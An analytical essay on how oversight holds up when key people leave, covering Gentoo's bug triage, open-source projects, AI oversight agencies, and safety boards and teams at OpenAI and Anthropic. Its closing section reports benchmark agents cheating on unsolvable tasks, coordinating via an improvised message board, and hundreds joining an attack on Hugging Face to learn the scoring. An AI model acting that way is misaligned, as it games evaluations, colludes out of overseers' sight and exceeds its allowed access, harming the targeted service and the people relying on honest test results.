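Before Alice became active, many people shared the work. In October 2004, about 170 people a month were assigning reports to others. Alice later estimated that she had spent about four hours a day on the work and said she had been practically the only person doing it. Users benefited, as the typical waits for a first response and for a solution each fell to less than a tenth of what they had been. A colleague, whom the researchers call Bob, said that having one person do the job made duplicate reports much easier to find.

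Meanwhile, the other volunteers dealt with each other less and less. For every 30-day period, Zanetti and colleagues drew a network that linked two people if one had assigned a report to the other or added them to its mailing list. They then removed Alice to see how well connected the others were. Over two years, the share of the others in the largest connected group fell from about 75% to about 30%. In the earlier examples, the hub's place in the network was fixed, but at Gentoo the ties that could have replaced Alice disappeared while she was still there, probably because nobody needed them.

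The project had a warning in early 2007, when it suspended Alice for a couple of weeks after a quarrel with another contributor and response times briefly jumped. The volunteers did not reorganize the work. Alice made her last contribution on March 29, 2008, and left without notice. She said she left because the project's disruptive social environment had made her lose motivation, and she complained about time spent on paperwork.

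More people began assigning reports almost at once. Bob started a project to recruit volunteers for the job and write down how to do it. By the end of 2011 about 95% of contributors belonged to the largest connected group, a higher share than before Alice arrived, so by that measure the network had fully recovered. But responses and solutions again took more than ten times as long as they had under Alice, and the backlog grew because volunteers were resolving fewer bugs than users reported. Bob said the reports now mostly met the project's standards, but that answering them within a day was still a goal.

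Whether Gentoo ended up worse off than before Alice depends partly on the measure. Response times had also been long before she arrived, so her departure mostly ended an improvement that users had enjoyed for more than three years. The backlog was new, since volunteers had kept pace with new reports both before and during her time. Zanetti and colleagues caution that this is one case and that something else could have caused the changes. But routing the work through Alice clearly made the project faster, and it left the others badly prepared to do without her.

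An office could get most of the speed of relying on one coordinator, with less of the risk, if other people regularly did part of the coordinator's job. It could also plan a two-week absence for the coordinator, like the unplanned one at Gentoo in 2007, to find out what stops working.

### Measuring robustness and adaptivity

*Struggling with change* (Schweitzer, Zingg and Casiraghi, 2022) uses the Gentoo records to build a measure that might warn a group before it loses someone like Alice. Its two parts are robustness, which is how evenly the group shares its work, and adaptivity, which is how quickly more people are becoming involved in assigning that work.

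For robustness, the researchers start from the score that Callahan and colleagues used for militant groups, which is 1 for a star and 0 for a ring. They calculate it for the largest connected group in each 30-day period, subtract it from 1 and average the results. A star therefore has a robustness of 0. For adaptivity, they count the people who assign tasks and compare the number with the count six months earlier. After rescaling both measures to lie between 0 and 1, they combine them:

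resilience = R(1 − A) + A(1 − R)

Here R is robustness and A is adaptivity. A group with R = 0.9 and A = 0.2 scores 0.74, one with R = 0.2 and A = 0.8 scores 0.68, and one with both at 0.9 scores only 0.18. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that a well-organized group has a lot to lose from change, while a badly organized one has a lot to gain. That may be true of change in general, but an oversight body preparing for resignations would want its work evenly shared and more people learning to coordinate it. It would therefore probably learn more from the two separate measures than from the combined score.

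Gentoo's robustness began to fall after 2004, years before Alice left, so the warning would have come in time. Adaptivity is harder to interpret. Schweitzer and colleagues report that it rose at first under Alice, because she gave tasks to more developers. But their definition counts the people who hand out tasks, and Zanetti and colleagues found that the number of people doing this fell while she was active. The data also end in October 2008, seven months after she left, so they can't show how the group recovered.

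### Software that depends on one or two people

Gentoo had other volunteers, but many software projects have hardly any. Until 2014 one developer maintained OpenSSL, the encryption software used by two thirds of all web servers. That year a serious flaw in OpenSSL, nicknamed Heartbleed, affected millions of sites.

Programmers call the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble its truck factor, because a truck might hit them. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study identified each file's main author, the developer who knows it best, from who created the file and who has changed it most. It defined the truck factor as the smallest number of developers who together are main authors for at least half the files.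 The truck factor was one for 57% of the projects and two for another 25%.

In 315 projects, or 16%, all of these key developers left at some point. The researchers counted developers as gone if they had contributed nothing for at least a year before the project's latest change. Some may only have been taking a break. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which all the core developers took at least one break and 45% stopped for a year or more.

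Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, which Avelino and colleagues defined as gaining at least one new key developer. One new developer was enough in 86% of these cases. Nearly two thirds of the recovered projects found one within a year, and after that the chances of recovery fell. About half recovered entirely through people who had already contributed, while newcomers helped the rest. Most of the other 187 projects degraded rather than collapsed. They still received small changes, but nobody took charge of them.

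Having more key developers does not help a project if they all leave around the same time. The Point Cloud Library, a large project, had six key developers, who all joined in its first year, 2011. Five had left by May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. The non-profit organization that had supported the project also seems to have become inactive in 2014.

Older projects were less likely to recover. Projects that recovered were typically three years old when they lost their key developers, compared with four for those that did not. Avelino and colleagues suggest that some older projects had all the features they needed and no longer attracted developers. The real survival rate may be lower than 41%, because the sample included only popular projects and excluded any labelled as unmaintained.

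Of the 33 rescuers who answered a survey, about half had stepped in because they used the software themselves. An oversight body may have no such volunteers, since the companies that know its work best are the ones it checks. The rescuers were most often helped by a friendly, active owner or other member, and their most common obstacle was lack of time.

The next most common obstacle was getting permission to change the official version of the code. Anyone may copy open-source software and work on the copy, but only the owner can let someone change the original, and in these projects the owner had often disappeared. An employer can reassign a departed worker's access the same day if someone still there has the authority to do it.

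## Government AI oversight bodies when their heads leave or are removed

Unlike an abandoned software project, a government office that loses its head has someone above it who can appoint a replacement the same day. But whoever makes the appointment can often also change what the office does, so observers of AI oversight disagree about how much damage a director's departure causes.

One view is that these bodies can keep working when their heads leave, because the staff stay and know how to run the tests, and the agreements with AI companies belong to the office rather than its head. Jordan's argument about bureaucracies would apply to civil servants at least as well as to militants. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, MacKenzie took this view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, on behalf of the advocacy group Americans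 for Responsible Innovation. He described the change as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties.

The other view is that such bodies are fragile, because whoever appoints the head can also redirect the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted agencies and is open to outside interests, which undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. If this view is right, good records and trained deputies offer little protection, because a well-run office will carry out new instructions as efficiently as the old ones.

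The renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a useful test case because it has lost leaders and, at other times, some of its duties.

### Three departures in eighteen months

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February 2025. NIST's director, who would normally cover for a missing institute director, had left a few weeks earlier, so neither organization had a permanent head (Fortune, 2025).

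| Date | Who led the centre | What happened to its work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kelly announces her departure | |
| June 2025 | | The Commerce Secretary renames it CAISI and gives it a new list of duties |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns is out within days, and Chris Fall replaces him | |
| May 2026 | Fall | It signs testing agreements with three AI companies |
| June 2026 | Fall | Officials tell it to stop publishing its model reviews |
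| July 20, 2026 | Fall resigns, and NIST's director becomes acting head | |
| November 2026 | NIST's director, still acting | It publishes draft guidance under another new name |

Accounts differ on how Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being hired when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Whichever account is right, he had no time to change how the centre worked and can't have taken much knowledge of it with him.

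Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after about three months as director of the Commerce Department's AI standards office. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the department gave no reason. In Axios' *Scoop*, a department official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. If so, the department had planned for the vacancy but had nobody ready to fill it. It expected to announce a new director within weeks.

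Raman himself took over as acting director three weeks after he was sworn in at NIST. He was still leading both organizations in September, according to the American National Standards Institute's bulletin *Movers and Shakers* (2026), and on November 8, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader. By then the centre's name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

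### The work that continued

The centre kept working through most of this. On May 5, less than two weeks after news of Fall's selection, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Other people had probably done most of the work before Fall arrived, since he could hardly have negotiated all three agreements from scratch in that time. Two sources familiar with the centre later told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had under President Biden.

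CAISI also kept publishing some of its results. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17, three days before Fall resigned. The centre had tested a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found it about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released the previous December. The Chinese model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

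NIST's list of the centre's releases also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which the same company released in August, and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing. On November 24, four months into Raman's time as acting director, the centre asked for public comments by February 22, 2027, on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, for example to carry out a cyberattack.

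This is what the robust view predicts, though four months is a short time to test it. Any damage may take years to show, as it did with the coauthors of scientists who died, and a guidance document published in November may have been nearly finished in July. ABC News reports that the centre has also lost other staff, but doesn't say how many.

Some of the remaining staff may matter more than the director. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and singles out Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. If Christiano resigned, his departure might attract less attention than Fall's but do more harm, because nobody could take over his knowledge as quickly as Raman took over Fall's authority.

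### What CAISI lost while it had a director

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect.

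According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's report, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

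The centre went quiet under an order that came about six weeks before Fall left as director on July 20, and it published guidance after Fall's departure. These dates suggest that the restriction came from above and had little to do with the vacancy.

Having a director didn't give CAISI much influence either. In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model in question only days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre also played a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

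The centre's official duties hardly changed. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 renaming, lists six, including making voluntary agreements with AI developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The current list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the same, apart from the replacement of "AI" with "SI". But the centre lost permission to publish some of its findings and its position as the main office testing AI for the government, and comparing the two lists would not reveal either loss.

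Outsiders can't easily tell how much the publishing order has held back, because they can't count unpublished reports. The centre has released some work since June, so ABC News's report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong. But both models it has written about since then are Chinese, as were the DeepSeek models it reviewed before the order, so the restriction may mainly affect reviews of American models.

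The two kinds of loss may also be connected. When the White House removes a director because of a former employer, staff can see that the same could happen to them. Fall may have resigned because the centre had lost influence, in which case the weaker mandate led to the vacancy. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to argue for the centre than a full-time director. As in the studies of militant groups, the effects of losing a leader are hard to separate from the effects of other events at the time.

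The centre's independence came into question again in the autumn. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI, as Duster reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News fear officials could alter or bury findings to please the tech industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A new permanent director would not settle this disagreement, because the White House could give the same instructions to anyone in the job.

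### The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

Temporary leadership alone does not seem to be enough to weaken an oversight body. In September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) appointed an interim director, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency. AISI has still had more visible results than CAISI. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

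That comparison isn't entirely fair to the American centre. Companies choose what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have passed on findings privately. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. Its funding is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to ABC News. The ratios differ because Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a two-year loan, while ABC News counts only the regular $10 million. Both imply that Britain spends somewhere between $80 million and $90 million.

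A larger staff makes it easier to cover for a missing director, and AISI's people also have better connections inside government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. So when AISI has an interim director, other staff can also get its findings to ministers.

The British institute, though, has little more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government department, has no regulatory powers and, like CAISI, relies on companies to cooperate. A government could shrink or redirect it without changing any AI law. Ministers already changed its emphasis once, in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

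The European Union's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission set it up in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act and appointed Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, as its first director. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff.

| | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | NIST's director, acting since July 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | First director appointed in 2024 |
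| Size | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Over three times CAISI's staff | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Source of its duties | A list issued by the Commerce Department | Government policy | The AI Act and Commission decisions |
| Can it compel AI companies? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and order changes. As adopted in 2024, it also allowed the Commission, from August 2026, to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers belong to the Commission, so they don't lapse when a director leaves. Removing these powers would take new legislation, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

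The office has less protection than the law it enforces. It is a department of the Commission, which can reorganize it, move its staff or give it a new director. A Commission that wanted good relations with AI companies could also investigate slowly and fine rarely without amending the law. The office would then keep its powers but use them less. As at CAISI, this change would not be visible from comparing legal texts.

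### A privacy board without a quorum

A law can give an oversight body a secure mandate and still leave it unable to act. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether the government's counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights, is designed the way many people would design an AI oversight body. Congress gave it five seats with six-year terms, allowed no more than three members from one party, and required three members for a quorum.

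One seat was already empty in January 2025, when the White House asked the three Democratic members to resign. They refused, and the president removed them on January 27, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. Because of the empty seat, removing any two of the four sitting members would have ended the quorum.

Without a quorum, the board couldn't open new oversight projects or issue reports in its own name. Staff could continue projects the board had already approved, and Williams could publish her own views. CAISI, by contrast, could still start work but needed permission to publish it.

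A board can lose its quorum without anyone being fired. The same board could not act from early 2017 until October 2018 because members left and nobody filled their seats. A president can therefore stop a board's work by not nominating replacements.

Other institutions may be relying on a board that can't act. In 2023 the European Commission decided that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States under a new agreement, partly because the privacy board would review how American agencies handled complaints. French member of parliament Philippe Latombe challenged the decision. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025, but it judged the decision on the facts as they stood in 2023, when the board still had a quorum.

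Two of the removed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. The law governing the board doesn't say when a president may remove a member, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful. He reasoned that Congress had designed the board to be independent and that it couldn't do its job if the president could fire members at will. In July an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

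The case is part of a longer dispute about how far Congress can protect officials from removal by the president. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the commissioners who jointly run the Federal Trade Commission. In *Seila Law* (2020), it rejected the same protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because a single director held so much executive power. The 2020 ruling would also apply to a powerful AI regulator with one director.

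The Supreme Court's position on boards had also begun to shift by the time Walton ruled. The next day, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let the president keep two dismissed members of federal labour boards out of office while their cases continued. It reasoned that the government faced a greater risk of harm if a removed official kept using executive power than the official faced if kept out. In December 2025 it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the government asked it to overturn the 1935 decision.

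The timing of court rulings matters to a board almost as much as the final judgment. Walton ruled in the members' favour nearly four months after they lost their jobs, and the ruling stood for less than six weeks before the appeals court suspended it. Back pay can compensate a member who eventually wins, but the board still loses the investigations it couldn't open in the meantime.

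## Safety oversight inside AI companies when key people leave

The dismissed members of the privacy board could at least ask a court to reinstate them. People who check AI models inside a company seldom can, because the employer that created their team can usually dissolve it. Directors are in a stronger position because they have formal authority over the chief executive, but when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in November 2023, most of the directors who did so lost their seats within days.

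### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, the nonprofit's directors kept control and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who quit the same day.

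After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal but signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a board seat.

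The board appointed two interim chief executives in those few days. Each immediately received the formal powers of the job, but neither could take over Altman's standing with staff and investors. OpenAI was in danger mainly because almost everyone else could leave too, which would have left the directors in control of a company with very few staff.

Accounts of the board's motive differ. Gioino reports that safety concerns were part of it. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review, the board acted within its authority and because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. In 2026, former directors testified in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit that Altman had misled them. If the review is right, the crisis is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats safety warnings, but it still shows how hard it can be for a board to dismiss a popular chief executive.

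Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the board made OpenAI less safe by acting. They compare the case with that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and state divestments followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

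Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman is still in charge but the directors most concerned about safety have left, along with leading researchers who shared their concern. But some of those researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows what Altman would have done if the board had kept quiet. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to study, and the arrangement at the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced a crisis. Their evidence shows more clearly why the directors lost. In both disputes, the directors had the right to decide but needed the cooperation of people who disagreed with them.

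In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. These powers belong to offices rather than individuals. But according to Gioino, nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Altman selected the current board. The two boards therefore provide little redundancy, because one set of resignations could empty both.

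Fried worries that these directors are as free to override investors as the 2023 directors were. Fried doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, but argues that the arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may get along less well. Someone who cares mainly about safety might worry instead that directors the chief executive selected will never use their veto. Fried also would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure deters investors.

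### OpenAI's safety teams

Directors meet only occasionally, so employees do the daily work of finding out what a model can do. OpenAI has set up several teams for this and disbanded or reorganized most of them around the time their leaders left.

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work into other research groups, saying this would help it meet its safety goals. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over research on making models behave as intended, but left for Anthropic, a rival, less than three months later. In October 2024 OpenAI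 also split up its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. That team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that could match people at most work.

The next safety leader to leave was Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety for all of OpenAI. In July 2026, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that he was leaving as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that one executive would now oversee both teams. A shared boss may get safety findings to model builders sooner, but that person also has to settle disputes between the two teams and is responsible for the research that a safety warning might delay.

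Later that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes both accounts, which agree that senior people in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks and that nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. The dispute is partly about whether a team still exists when its work is divided this way.

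The new arrangement could make OpenAI less dependent on any one specialist, and experts who work beside model builders may notice problems earlier. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks. A model might combine hacking with biology in a way that neither group of experts would catch alone. OpenAI describes Jain as the person who connects the three subjects, so the arrangement relies on one central role, which had changed hands only weeks before. If Jain left, the harm to the arrangement would depend on whether the three research leaders also deal directly with each other.

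Jordan's argument about bureaucracies assumes that a departure leaves a vacancy, which someone then fills. OpenAI has several times abolished or redesigned the job around the time its holder left, so no successor could take over the same job. The departures may not have caused these changes. A leader who learns that a team is about to lose its independence has a good reason to resign, so the reorganization may come first even if the resignation is reported first.

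Oversight can also depend on people who aren't leaders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's explanation and Balesni's. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

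Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Both men were what Cross and Prusak call boundary spanners, people who connect a group with outsiders. OpenAI can assign someone else to deal with METR, but that person will have to win METR's trust and will know what happened to Korbak.

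Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared. A company needs to protect secrets, and some of what safety staff know could help an attacker. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about their dismissal has already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, OpenAI's oversight may have lost criticism from staff who still work there, as well as the three researchers.

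### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and its owners wrote rules for what happens when the founders leave. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, describes two special shares that give their holders no right to the company's profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds a share in Anthropic that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the IPO filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

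The other share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and issuing more stock can't dilute that vote. This control ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so four founders could leave without ending it. Anthropic completed its share sale in November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

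*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, covers what the filing provides for after the founders are gone. The filing would split the board into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. It also covers the possible loss of the trust's share.

| Loss | What happens next |
|---|---|
| One to four co-founders leave the founders' company | The rest still control 50.1% of general votes |
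| Five or more have been gone for 90 days | Founder control ends, but the trust still elects most directors |
| Most of the remaining founders can't agree | Their share's votes follow the split among public shareholders |
| One trustee leaves | The other trustees elect a replacement |
| An outsider obtains the trust's share | Directors must still follow the rules on public benefit |
| The head of a safety team leaves | These rules have no effect |

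The rules guard well against the loss of one founder and against investors who want quicker profits, but much less well against the founders changing their minds. As founders leave, fewer people control the same 50.1% of the vote. When only three remain, two who agree can decide how to cast it.

The trust has already replaced some of its members. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, is among those who have left, according to Anthropic. In October, four of the trust's five seats were filled. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had joined since June. The other two trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

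Anthropic says the trustees' expertise includes AI safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees' backgrounds support this view, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. They can choose capable directors, but may depend on the company's own staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

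Empty seats on the company's board can matter more. The business ethicist Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority of the directors in April 2026. By early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. According to the post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), that left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The trust had therefore lost its working majority. The post predicted that Anthropic would amend its charter again before selling shares, so the tie-break may since have changed. The trust can also fill its own vacancies, provided it does so before an important vote.

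Critics have long asked whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could survive a serious disagreement with the company's owners. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent, which they called "a kind of failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike.

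Fried considers the same power the best feature of the design because trustees who know that investors can remove them will back off before a dispute becomes a crisis. They therefore keep some influence, whereas OpenAI's directors lost almost all of theirs. The threat of removal makes the trust less likely to act recklessly, but it may also force the trust to give way when it is right about a danger.

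The October filing seems to have moved this power closer to the company's own people. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees hold another special class of stock, with votes on a few matters. OpenAI's staff had no such votes in 2023 and had to threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given formal power to the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. That might let the company settle a dispute without a mass walkout, but it would not make the trust more likely to win.

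Anthropic defends founder control by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and says it also wants to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It has given one founder, its president Daniela Amodei, a seat on the board's nominating committee, using an exemption from a stock exchange rule that normally requires independent members. In October, the board's safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust had appointed to the board. If either resigned, the committee would have one member until the board named a replacement.

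### The December 2026 commitments

Anthropic designed its rules for itself, but in December 2026 it accepted a common set of deadlines along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. All six had signed an accord with the White House in September that set four goals but no dates. The Jerusalem Post carried Reuters' story on the deadlines as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

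By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) lists these commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

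The commitments on Stan's list create posts, but none of them limits a company's power to dismiss its safety staff, sets a minimum term for the auditor or requires a company to replace anyone who leaves. A company could form a team in December and dissolve it in February without breaking any of them, and OpenAI's history suggests that keeping a safety team is harder than starting one.

Financial auditing offers a model for stronger protection. A company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors within four business days if it dismisses its financial auditor or the auditor resigns. The company can still change auditors, but it must disclose the change. A similar rule for safety auditors and heads of safety would at least let outsiders ask why someone had gone.

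An outside auditor is harder to silence than an employee, because it has other clients and its own reputation to protect. But the company still pays the auditor and controls access to its models and staff. The auditor also needs employees who will explain what is missing from the test results. The three researchers dismissed from OpenAI urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Such monitors will learn less if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to them.

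## What happened when groups of AI agents lost their coordinators

METR, the nonprofit that figures in OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed researchers, had come to OpenAI to study an agent collective that lost its leading coordinators overnight. An agent collective is a set of AI agents that share information and divide work among themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the collective's history in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than a million message board entries. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

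The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI began running tens of thousands of them on July 7, 2026, and meant each to work alone. Some tasks had no valid solution. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found a message board that other agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. By the end of July 13 they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score the test. About 95% ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

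### A founder and its successor

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Late on July 8 it concluded that it couldn't solve the task in the intended way and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a smaller board several hours earlier without its knowledge, and the rest would probably have gathered there if PHASEONE10841 had never run.

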